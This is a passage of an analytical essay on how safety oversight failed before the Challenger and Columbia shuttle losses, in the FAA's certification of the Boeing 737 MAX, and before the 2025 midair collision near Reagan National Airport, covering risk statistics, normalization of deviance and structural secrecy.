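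The omitted points were the 16 flights without damage, which people thought had nothing to add about temperature. All 16 had flown at 66°F or above. Including them shows that damage was much more common on cold flights. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 above it. If cold had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250, though this overstates the evidence a little because nobody chose the four coldest flights before looking at the data. NASA used its safe flights to show that the shuttle was reliable, although they proved very little about that, and left the undamaged flights out of the temperature comparison, where they were strong evidence.

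Dalal and his colleagues fitted the data with logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with another quantity, such as temperature. One version modeled how many of a flight's six field joints had damage, and another modeled only whether the flight had any. Both gave strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and would have been about 2 percent if the launch had waited for 60°F.

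These estimates depend on several steps, which are easiest to follow in a similar analysis by a committee that audited NASA's hazard reviews, the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. For joints leak-checked at 200 pounds per square inch, its fitted model was:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = 8.3 − 0.17t

Here p is the chance that the first ring in a joint erodes, and t is the joint's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. At 75°F the formula gives about 1 percent. At 53°F it gives 33 percent, or two joints out of six, which matches the flight of January 1985. At 31°F it gives 95 percent.

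Erosion alone would not destroy a shuttle, so the committee multiplied the 95 percent by the share of eroded rings that had also let gas past (7 of 24), and by the share of those cases in which the backup ring had eroded too (2 of 7). The last factor was the chance that an eroded backup would fail, but none ever had, so the flights gave no data for it. If that chance was 1 in 4, the risk to the whole mission was about 11 percent. If an eroded backup was certain to fail, the risk was 39 percent. The committee called the calculation only an illustration. Any estimate of the risk of disaster from these flights has to rely on judgment for that last factor.

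The extrapolation is also long, since the flights covered 28 degrees, from 53°F to 81°F, and the forecast of 31°F was 22 degrees below the coldest of them. As a result, the 90 percent range for erosion at 31°F ran from about 50 percent to almost 100 percent. The National Academies committee also fitted its model only to flights, although its data table lists three ground firings, at 40°F, 45°F and 49°F, with no seal damage. A model with a pressure term could not have used those firings because the table gives no leak-check pressure for them, but an engineer who wanted to launch could fairly have cited them.

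The Rogers Commission had linked leak-check pressure to erosion in the field joints, but the committee found no statistically significant effect, a result it called "curious". The data were too limited to settle whether pressure mattered. At the top of the committee's range, raising the pressure from 50 to 200 would have multiplied the odds of erosion about elevenfold.

The 13 percent figure is not very reliable, but the evidence that cold increased the risk was much stronger. The committee's 90 percent range for the temperature effect included only values at which cold made the risk worse, and the forecast temperature was far below that of any earlier launch. That was enough to justify waiting for a warmer day.

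### When the risk itself changes

For the 87 safe missions between the accidents, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 3.4 percent, or 1 in 30. Both bounds assume constant risk. If the risk varied, each bound still holds for the average over its run, because a higher average would have made so many safe flights in a row very unlikely. But it does not hold for the next flight awaiting approval.

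NASA's safety analysts later estimated the shuttle's risk at earlier dates by applying a detailed model, based on 30 years of flights including both accidents, to the shuttle as it stood at those dates. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk changed in steps and did not fall much over the first 25 flights. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper account that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. Either NASA was lucky or the model, whose builders knew about both accidents, is too pessimistic about the early years.

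There is little independent evidence to decide this. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a 1 in 85 risk of loss per flight for the shuttle at that time and said this agreed well with the record of two losses in 129 flights. But that record is consistent with almost any risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 18.

John Shannon, who managed the shuttle program in 2011, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time". He was probably right that the size of the risk could not have been known, although there were warning signs. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) used the same model to estimate what a detailed assessment would have shown just before Challenger's last flight, without the lessons of the two accidents. They concluded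 that the true risk was about five times higher than such an assessment would have shown.

NASA's official risk estimates fell as the second run of safe flights grew. When flights resumed in 1988, the agency put the risk at 1 in 50, according to The New York Times (2005), and then revised it to 1 in 145, 1 in 161 and, in 1998, 1 in 254. (Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 234 for 1998.) Improvements NASA made in those years justified some of the change. The flights could not have justified it, because showing a risk as low as 1 in 254 from safe flights alone takes about 760 of them. Meanwhile, according to Benjamin and colleagues' hindsight model, the switch to a new gas for making foam had raised the risk by about 80 percent.

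Success can also increase risk. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, argued that repeated success changes how likely decision-makers think the next success is. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting the system based on what they think they have learned. They trim margins that have never been needed because those margins look wasteful. Starbuck and Milliken called this fine-tuning and argued that it makes success less likely and continues until something serious fails.

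Suppose the risk of losing a flight starts at 0.5 percent, and each safe flight encourages managers to trim enough margin to raise that risk by a tenth. By the 24th flight, the risk has grown ninefold, to about 4.5 percent, yet the chance of completing all 24 flights without a loss is still 64 percent. An overseer who estimated the risk from the flight record alone, using the 1/(n + 2) rule, would have lowered the estimate after every safe flight.

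Parts of the shuttle's history fit this argument. Hamlin found that risk could rise when managers traded safety margin for performance, and a follow-up on the increases, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), lists disabling the ejection seats as one cause. NASA also planned to run the main engines at higher power to lift heavier payloads, although blades cracked in about half the time at that power. Staffing margins may have changed in the same way. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) attributes large swings in the safety office's funding to accidents and periods of success.

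The hindsight model gives less support to fine-tuning as an explanation of Challenger, because it shows a high risk that stayed roughly level over the first 25 flights, where fine-tuning should have produced a clear rise. Success and experience also don't always increase risk. Benjamin and colleagues studied three families of early rockets, including the Soviet Soyuz and the American Atlas, and found that the chance of losing one typically halved over about 40 flights. They credited a policy of removing each hidden fault as soon as its cause became apparent, which NASA did not do with the booster joint.

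Feynman found one group at NASA that had not relaxed its standards. After programmers had checked the shuttle's flight software, a separate team tested it as a hostile customer would. An error found at that stage counted as very serious, even though it had harmed nobody, and the testers had found only about six in the history of the shuttle program. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests, which were expensive and seemed unnecessary so late in the program.

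## How known problems lost their seriousness on the way to the top

In *System Effects*, Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the burned O-rings and the falling foam, and knew the history of both problems. She therefore rejects the usual explanation for a failure of oversight, that people lower down hid bad news from those above them, and says the question is how people at the agency judged the risk. Her explanation is structural secrecy, which is easiest to understand by following a single judgment up the hierarchy.

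An engineer who examines a burned ring has to judge questions that the measurements don't settle, such as whether a laboratory test resembles a launch. He gives his manager his conclusion and some of his reasons, and the manager passes it on with fewer reasons, alongside conclusions about other parts. Although nobody lies to the administrator at the top, he learns only that the ring burned and that the specialists find this acceptable, not how close the judgment was. He can't redo the analysis, but he can ask whether the people below him did the required work, which they did.

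### Four levels of review

Vaughan describes the Flight Readiness Review as formal, adversarial and open to anyone at NASA. The Rogers Commission described its four levels, starting from the bottom. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. At Level III, NASA's project managers reviewed those certificates. At Level II, the shuttle program manager at Johnson Space Center collected endorsements from every project. At Level I, the associate administrator for space flight chaired a review at headquarters. A Mission Management Team then took over for the last 48 hours before launch and dealt with anything new.

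The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified two reasons why information disappeared on its way up. Briefings had to get shorter as more parts of the shuttle came together in one meeting. Each level also had to reach a consensus before it reported to the next, so an argument settled at Level III could reach Level II only as an agreed position. Everyone responsible signed at the end, but the Board thought this in effect made no one accountable, because each signatory could point to a signature below his own.

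Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, signed the certificate for Challenger's boosters on 9 January 1986. Lawrence Mulloy, his counterpart at Marshall, endorsed it on 15 January. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-rings in either document, or anywhere in the "several inches of paper" that the reviews for that launch produced. Information about the joints could have reached the top in two other ways. A group of Thiokol and Marshall engineers who were testing the joint could have passed it on, but they did not report to Level II. It could also have come up in the discussion of anomalies from earlier flights, but by then burned rings no longer counted as anomalies.

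The Commission also found that Jesse Moore, who chaired the Level I review, and Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, did not know about the launch constraint on the boosters or its six waivers. Mulloy, asked whom he had told about the rings, had testified, "Everyone, sir." The Commission called the contrast between his testimony and their ignorance disturbing, and it wrote elsewhere that NASA had minimized the joint's problems in briefings to management. Vaughan's claim that everyone knew is therefore too broad. Headquarters had heard about burned rings at several reviews, but its senior officials did not know that the booster project had formally restricted launches because of them. Mulloy had imposed the constraint and waived it himself, which allowed the matter to stay at Level III. The record gives some support to blaming the organization's structure and some to blaming Mulloy's failure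 to report.

The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded in its 1986 investigation that the reviews had worked exactly as NASA designed them. Reviewers checked that each project had dealt with its known problems by the accepted procedure. The committee said, in a finding quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, that such reviews could not replace engineering analysis and that no one could expect them to stop a flight over "a design flaw that Project management had already determined an acceptable risk."

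More thorough reviews may not be enough to fix oversight. Vaughan reports that after Challenger, NASA let working engineers, who had previously attended only the lower levels of review, take part in the whole process. Astronauts joined the final review and signed the authorization to launch. The foam problem still passed NASA's most rigorous review. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, a senior shuttle manager, reread the tank project's October 2002 case for flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed her e-mail, in which she wrote, "Rationale was lousy then and still is."

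### The Challenger teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, the Mission Management Team discussed how a freezing night would affect the launch pad's drains, safety showers and fire equipment. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody mentioned the O-rings. Around the same time, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, heard the forecast and called a meeting of engineers, who were alarmed. Ebeling phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site. McDonald asked the engineers to recommend a launch temperature and insisted that this be an engineering decision, not a program management decision.

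After a first conference call at 5:45 p.m., managers at Marshall disagreed about what Thiokol was recommending. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and advised warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Reinartz told Marshall's director about the call that evening, but testified that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Level II. So when the main discussion began, the doubt about the launch had not gone beyond Level III.

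The second call started at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Nobody had thought to invite safety staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later observed that NASA had no procedure for reopening a readiness review on the night before a launch, so the participants followed the formal habits of the review. Thiokol's engineers faxed their charts, some of them handwritten. Roger Boisjoly explained that a cold, hard ring would seal more slowly, and compared it to trying to "shove a brick into a crack." When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness." Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more soot.

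Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which any had flown. Mulloy reviewed the reasons Thiokol had given for earlier flights and said the new data did not change them. He also asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The question was rude but had some substance, since Thiokol was proposing, the night before a launch, a limit that could disrupt every winter launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

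Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk off the line, but the caucus lasted about half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another Thiokol engineer, walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each man stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers present decided to recommend launching. Mason testified that he had been influenced by tests in which a ring still sealed with 0.125 inches of rubber cut away. Those tests concerned erosion, but the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal in time.

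When the call resumed, Kilminster read the new reasoning from a notepad. A Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. Engineers who still objected testified that management's authority had intimidated them, that they were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide, and that they lacked the quantitative data to keep arguing. Other participants had kept relevant information to themselves all evening because the joint was not their specialty or they had not worked on it recently. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that nobody polled the participants or invited dissent.

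NASA and Thiokol each relied on the other's judgment. Hardy could press his objections because he believed Thiokol would hold its ground if the danger was real. Lund testified that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. Mason said such remarks had made little difference to him but had probably affected the engineers more. The call ended at 11:15 p.m. with a recommendation to launch.

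Moore and Aldrich did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation. The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. That may well be right, but a message to them might not have included all the facts. By the end of the call Thiokol's official position was that the shuttle could fly, and a summary in the style of the readiness reviews might have reported only that.

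### Sixteen days with Columbia

NASA had much more time in 2003 than in 1986 and involved many more people. On 17 January, the day after launch, photo analysts sent film clips of the foam strike to hundreds of staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that one team of analysts included nearly as many people as the whole Challenger teleconference, and sometimes more. If haste or ordinary secrecy had been the main trouble in 1986, the engineers' concerns should have fared better in 2003.

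None of the cameras had a clear view of the impact. One had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The photo analysts asked that day for pictures of Columbia in orbit, which the military could take. By late afternoon, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, senior managers were not very concerned and had decided that analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend. Engineers at Boeing, a shuttle contractor, worked through the weekend anyway, joining NASA colleagues in what became the Debris Assessment Team. Under NASA's procedures, the team should have had formal status and a direct line to the program's managers, but it got neither. Its only instruction was to report by 24 January.

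The team used Crater to estimate the damage to the heat-shield tiles. Crater is an equation that predicts how deep a projectile will penetrate from its size, density and speed and the tile's strength. Boeing had tested it with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The Board estimated that the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times as large, and the team believed at the time that it was 640 times as large. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not allow for a tile's denser bottom layer.

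The wing's front edge was made of hard carbon panels instead of tiles, so the team adapted a similar method based on tests with small pieces of ice. This method indicated that a strike at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel. In one of the team's scenarios, the debris hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that foam, being lighter than ice, would not penetrate even at that angle. They concentrated on the tiles, but the foam had hit the front edge.

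Everyone on the Debris Assessment Team agreed that they needed pictures. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, e-mailed his engineering managers on 21 January to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" The next morning Wayne Hale, the manager who had received the photo analysts' request, asked the Defense Department to start planning. Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, called several colleagues to ask who had a "requirement" for pictures. None of them did, and she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it, and a NASA liaison officer later asked the military to help keep such requests to official channels. According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage.

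The team took the cancellation as an answer to its own request, although it was partly a response to Hale's. A contractor's manager told Rocha's co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need." When the Board asked members of the team what the term meant, most of them shrugged. To show a need for pictures, the team had to show that the damage might be severe, and it needed the pictures to do that. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed a colleague a printout, but he never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

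The team presented its findings at 7 a.m. on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the engineers supporting the mission. So many people came that some stood in the hallway. During the 40-minute briefing, the team stressed how uncertain its results were. But its key slide on the tiles was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration," and the huge difference in size between the foam and the test pieces appeared at the very bottom. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, analyzed the slide for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and suggested that the title should have called the models irrelevant.

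An hour later McCormack summarized the findings for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. The transcript shows that he passed on some of the uncertainties, although the Board wrote that they dropped out at this stage. He told Ham that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. He did not mention that the calculation was far outside the range of the tests, and he introduced Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool." Ham asked whether "no burn-through" meant that the damage would only require repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed. The official minutes, which Ham signed, did not mention the foam.

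In this case structural secrecy explains only part of what went wrong. The weakness of the Crater analysis was lost between one meeting and the next. But two days earlier Ham had asked colleagues in writing whether they could say that foam was too light ever to endanger the orbiter. Lambert Austin, who was responsible for integrating the shuttle's systems, replied "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. Austin had therefore told Ham, the head of the Mission Management Team, plainly that disaster was possible, and she did not reopen the question of pictures. The Board acknowledged that the senior managers had asked the right question but wrote that "little follow-through occurred."

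The engineers also gave managers some grounds for confidence. On 27 January a manager asked Rocha and several others whether they agreed that the foam posed no threat to the flight, and all of them said yes, although most still wanted pictures. Favorable results also reached more people than unfavorable ones. Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at another NASA center, arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tires. He sent the favorable results to a wide group of engineers and the worst ones only to his own managers and a few others.

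### Having to prove that flight was unsafe

Readiness reviews normally required a contractor to show that its hardware was safe to fly. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that the opposite happened on the night of the teleconference. A colleague of his said Thiokol had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe." Lund said he was used to defending Thiokol's readiness to Marshall, and realized only days later that he had spent the evening looking for proof that the motor would fail. The evidence was too weak to prove that the motor was safe or that it was unsafe, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

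Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that his task had been impossible. Five of the joints did not fail the next morning, so a proof that all would fail would have been wrong. The engineers were right that cold made failure more likely, but that was not the kind of claim their managers were asking them to prove.

The data were missing partly because of the earlier decisions to accept the damage. Boisjoly and Thompson had been trying since October 1985 to get more measurements of how cold rubber behaves. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board explained that such work had a low priority because NASA had already classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. Likewise, nobody had tested what a large piece of foam would do to the front of a wing, because reviewers had long treated foam as a repair problem. Once NASA had accepted an anomaly, it did little to study it, so engineers who later became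 worried had no numbers to support a challenge. They did know in each case that the new event lay outside all previous experience, but managers gave that fact little weight.

Managers were less strict about evidence that favored flying than about evidence against it. During Columbia's mission, Ham and her colleagues relied on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer close to the program's managers, who advised that any damage would only require repairs. He was an expert on tiles but not on the carbon panels, and nobody asked him for an analysis. The Board observed that people with standing could persuade by assertion, without the numbers that others needed.

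Managers can't stop a mission for every worried engineer, but caution would have been much less disruptive for Columbia than for Challenger. Thiokol's limit would have delayed a launch and perhaps restricted others. Turning Columbia so that the military could photograph its wing would have interrupted some science experiments without committing anyone to further action. Even if Ham was right to doubt that a damaged shuttle could be saved, she had no study to support her view, and the Board found that managers had never looked into the question.

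After Columbia, NASA's Diaz Team, an internal group that drew lessons for the whole agency, advised treating anomalies as problems "until proven otherwise." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board suggested a demand that any shuttle manager could have made during the flight: "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." The Debris Assessment Team could not have proved this without the pictures it had asked for but did not get.

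## How safety bodies came to depend on those they checked

NASA had safety offices at the time of both shuttle losses, but the Rogers Commission described the agency's safety system before Challenger as "silent" and listed "inadequate trend analysis" among its faults. A safety body can fail to give warning for several reasons. It may depend on the people it checks for its funding or its staff's careers. It may be independent but unable to see the evidence, or it may have the evidence but nobody assigned to look for patterns in it. NASA's reforms after 1986 mainly tried to make its safety bodies independent, but did not succeed.

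### The safety office NASA built after Challenger

The Rogers Commission asked for a headquarters safety office with "direct authority" over safety work throughout NASA. The office's head would report straight to the administrator, and its staff would be independent of the programs they oversaw. NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, created an office in July 1986, and it soon began studying shuttle anomalies, overtime and shortages of spare parts. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA never gave it direct authority. Each spaceflight center kept its own safety office, which reported to the center's director. NASA also moved control of the shuttle program from Johnson Space Center to headquarters, copying the Apollo arrangement, and then moved it back in 1996.

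In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the safety offices at NASA's centers got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to judge. Congress had ordered NASA to set up separate safety offices after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, but those offices had also drawn their money from the programs they oversaw. The auditors recommended central funding. NASA did not adopt it, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problems 13 years later.

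Cuts then weakened the offices further. The shuttle program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before Columbia. In 1996 NASA began handing shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor would provide "oversight" of production and safety, while NASA kept what it called "insight" through reviews and metrics. NASA cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over management roles. By 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle program decided "on its own how much safety and engineering oversight it needs."

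The foam loss began long before these cuts, but the cuts left fewer people outside the program's management who knew enough to question the practice.

NASA also did not fix its trend analysis. In 1999 a review team found deficiencies in the systems for tracking problems and waivers, and four years later NASA still had no program-wide database of risk and safety figures. This mattered because someone assigned to count foam losses from the left bipod ramp could have found most of them before 2003, in pictures NASA had owned for years.

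NASA meanwhile told outsiders that the shuttle was getting safer. William Readdy, a senior NASA official, testified in September 2001 that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk "by more than a factor of five". His figure roughly matches the fall in NASA's official risk estimates, which the flight record could not support.

### An independent panel and its passing grade

NASA also had an outside overseer, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the 1967 fire to review safety studies and operating plans. The law allowed up to four of its nine members to be NASA employees, but few NASA employees served on it in the years before Columbia. Its support staff came mostly from NASA. In November 1996 the panel published a thorough review of the new contract and concluded that the effort to streamline the program "has not inadvertently created unacceptable flight or ground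 risks."

The panel gave a passing grade partly because NASA was still putting the contract into effect, and the consequences took years to appear. It also asked only whether streamlining had created new dangers. The foam problem was 15 years older than the contract, so the panel could have answered that question correctly and still missed the foam. NASA's paperwork probably gave the panel little help, because the agency was already closing foam losses as "in-family". Independence protected the panel from pressure, but it gave the members no reason to reopen a matter that the program's records listed as closed.

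After several close calls, NASA chartered the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team in 1999. The team concluded that the program was wrongly using past success to justify accepting more risk, and that its safety organization was not independent enough. The first conclusion is nearly a definition of normalization of deviance. It was written more than three years before Columbia's last flight, which shows that people can recognize the process while it is under way. But as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board summarized it, the diagnosis covered the whole program and did not single out the foam. NASA responded by forming another team, which recommended removing barriers to communication and seeking expert advice on how to do it.

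In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, with NASA and the contractor holding the other two. The proposal would have supplied the authority that the headquarters office lacked. It might not have saved Columbia, because the papers for Columbia's last readiness review left out the foam strike of October 2002, and a safety official with the power to stop the launch would have needed another way to learn of it.

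### Boeing's employees as the FAA's representatives

The FAA had much more formal power than NASA's safety office, since no new airliner could carry passengers in the United States without an FAA certificate. But it relied on manufacturers for much of the work behind each certificate. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives checked Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf. Delegation makes practical sense because a manufacturer's engineers know a design far better than a small government office can. It also means that a regulator learns about an aircraft largely from the company that wants to sell it.

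Two crashes exposed the weakness of this arrangement. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes. The FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it first approved in 1967. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

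Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. MCAS acted on readings from only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight, false readings from that sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times before the pilots lost control.

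Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual maneuvers at high speed. The system could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees, and it needed a second measurement, of the force on the aircraft, before it would act. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second measurement. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not, and in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

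This resembles structural secrecy, because the information existed inside the FAA without reaching the people who needed it. But House investigators also accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment", one of their five themes according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The others include pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. Vaughan's explanation of Challenger, which doesn't require anyone to have hidden anything, therefore covers only part of the MAX case.

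Managers at the FAA also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor. Investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described one dispute over how well the MAX's rudder cables would survive fragments from a burst engine, and another over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. Neither dispute concerned MCAS, so they are evidence about the FAA's relationship with Boeing rather than about the cause of the crashes. The committee called that relationship "regulatory capture", the term for a regulator that has come to serve the industry it regulates.

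The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the cut-off switches or the uncommanded movement of the stabilizer, so the next crew knew nothing about the remedy. Even a fully independent regulator could have learned little about the near miss from that log entry.

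Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. House investigators took this as proof that the regulations were flawed. The case also indicates that compliance can provide little assurance when the regulator's certification engineers work from an outdated description of the software.

The MAX is a better example of weakened assurance than of normalization of deviance. It had carried passengers for only 17 months before the first crash, so there was no long record of harmless MCAS failures for anyone to get used to. The 2025 collision near Washington had a much longer history.

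### The records of close encounters near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River on a published path called Route 4, and the jet was about to land on runway 33, whose approach crosses the river. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, calculated that a helicopter directly above the east bank, at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The gap was smaller farther out over the water.

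The FAA had not designed the helicopter routes to keep helicopters and airliners apart, although some Army pilots assumed it had. Controllers relied instead on visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft takes responsibility for staying clear of it. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported twice that he had the jet in sight, and the controller approved visual separation each time. Homendy (2026), the head of the NTSB, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that visual separation had worked so often that controllers found it harder to notice when it was failing.

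Federal databases held a long record of helicopters and airliners flying close to each other near the airport. The table gives the main counts from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Type of record | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart and less than 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart and less than 200 feet vertically (included in the row above) | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 85 |
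| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of such close calls | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 |
| Automated risk reports, all types of aircraft | June 2022 – May 2025 | 874 |

News coverage often cited the largest number, 15,214 encounters, without explaining its limits. Those encounters made up 1.6 percent of commercial flights at the airport, and the radar data do not show whether the pilots could see each other. Many were probably routine visual separation. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are more alarming. Price (2026) also noted in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones.

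Years without a collision were weak evidence that the route was safe. By the rule of three, 15,214 encounters without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to about 1 in 5,000 per encounter. At the average rate of 390 encounters a month, a risk that high would mean a collision about every 13 months.

### Why nobody at the FAA acted on them

The figures FAA analysts did watch were reassuring. Airliners carry a system that orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and the FAA's data-sharing program tracked these orders. Airliners near Reagan National received 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But to avoid false alarms, the system does not issue such orders to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, and the jet and the helicopter collided at about 278 feet. The analysts also combined all the traffic at each airport, so the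 helicopters did not stand out.

Another FAA system automatically scanned radar data for risky encounters and produced the 874 reports in the table. Reviewers judged each report separately, which hid the pattern, as it had with the booster burns. According to the NTSB, they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They classed none of the 874 as a near midair collision, a term the FAA defines to include a possible collision between aircraft less than 500 feet apart. In a separate set of radar data, airliners and helicopters on the two river routes came that close more than five times a month.

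Nobody at the FAA routinely combined the radar data to look for such a pattern. In 2022 the agency introduced a review process that would have included this kind of analysis, but suspended it for revision after three months. An FAA order required annual reviews of helicopter route charts, but the agency could not produce records of any for the Washington area.

Some of the tower's controllers had recognized the danger without these statistics. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group with local helicopter operators and proposed moving or abolishing that stretch of Route 4. They later asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the pilots' chart. The FAA refused because its charting rules reserved hotspots for movements on the ground. Members of the group recalled getting little explanation of why their proposals to move the route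 failed. The missing analysis is therefore only part of the explanation, since people who knew the airspace well had warned the FAA, though a count of encounters would have given them stronger evidence.

Other safeguards had also weakened. The tower normally had separate positions for helicopters and airliners, but supervisors could combine them. Until 2023, a supervisor who did so had to log the time and the reason. The tower then dropped the requirement, and the NTSB thought this probably made combining the positions seem normal. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both, although there were enough staff to separate them.

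Helicopters also often exceeded the altitude limit. In the 13 months to January 2025, they did so at least once on 260 of the 523 flights over the part of Route 4 that included the collision site. The pilots may not have known they were breaking the rule, in which case they had not come to accept breaking it. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* blames the Army for failing to make its pilots aware of how far their altimeters could be wrong. The FAA had radar tracks that would have revealed the problem but had never used them to check for it.

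After the accident, several people quickly found the pattern. Journalists at CBS News analyzed FAA data and found that helicopters on missions like the Black Hawk's had come within 1,000 feet of other aircraft 687 times in 52 months. By April 2025 the FAA had used its own radar data to examine helicopter routes at other airports. In March 2025 Homendy told reporters that the FAA could have used the data "any time", according to FlightGlobal. The FAA could have done the analysis, but the journalists knew what kind of accident to look for. Before January 2025 an analyst would have had to pick out this danger from records of more than 120 million flights.

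### Independence, access and a named analyst

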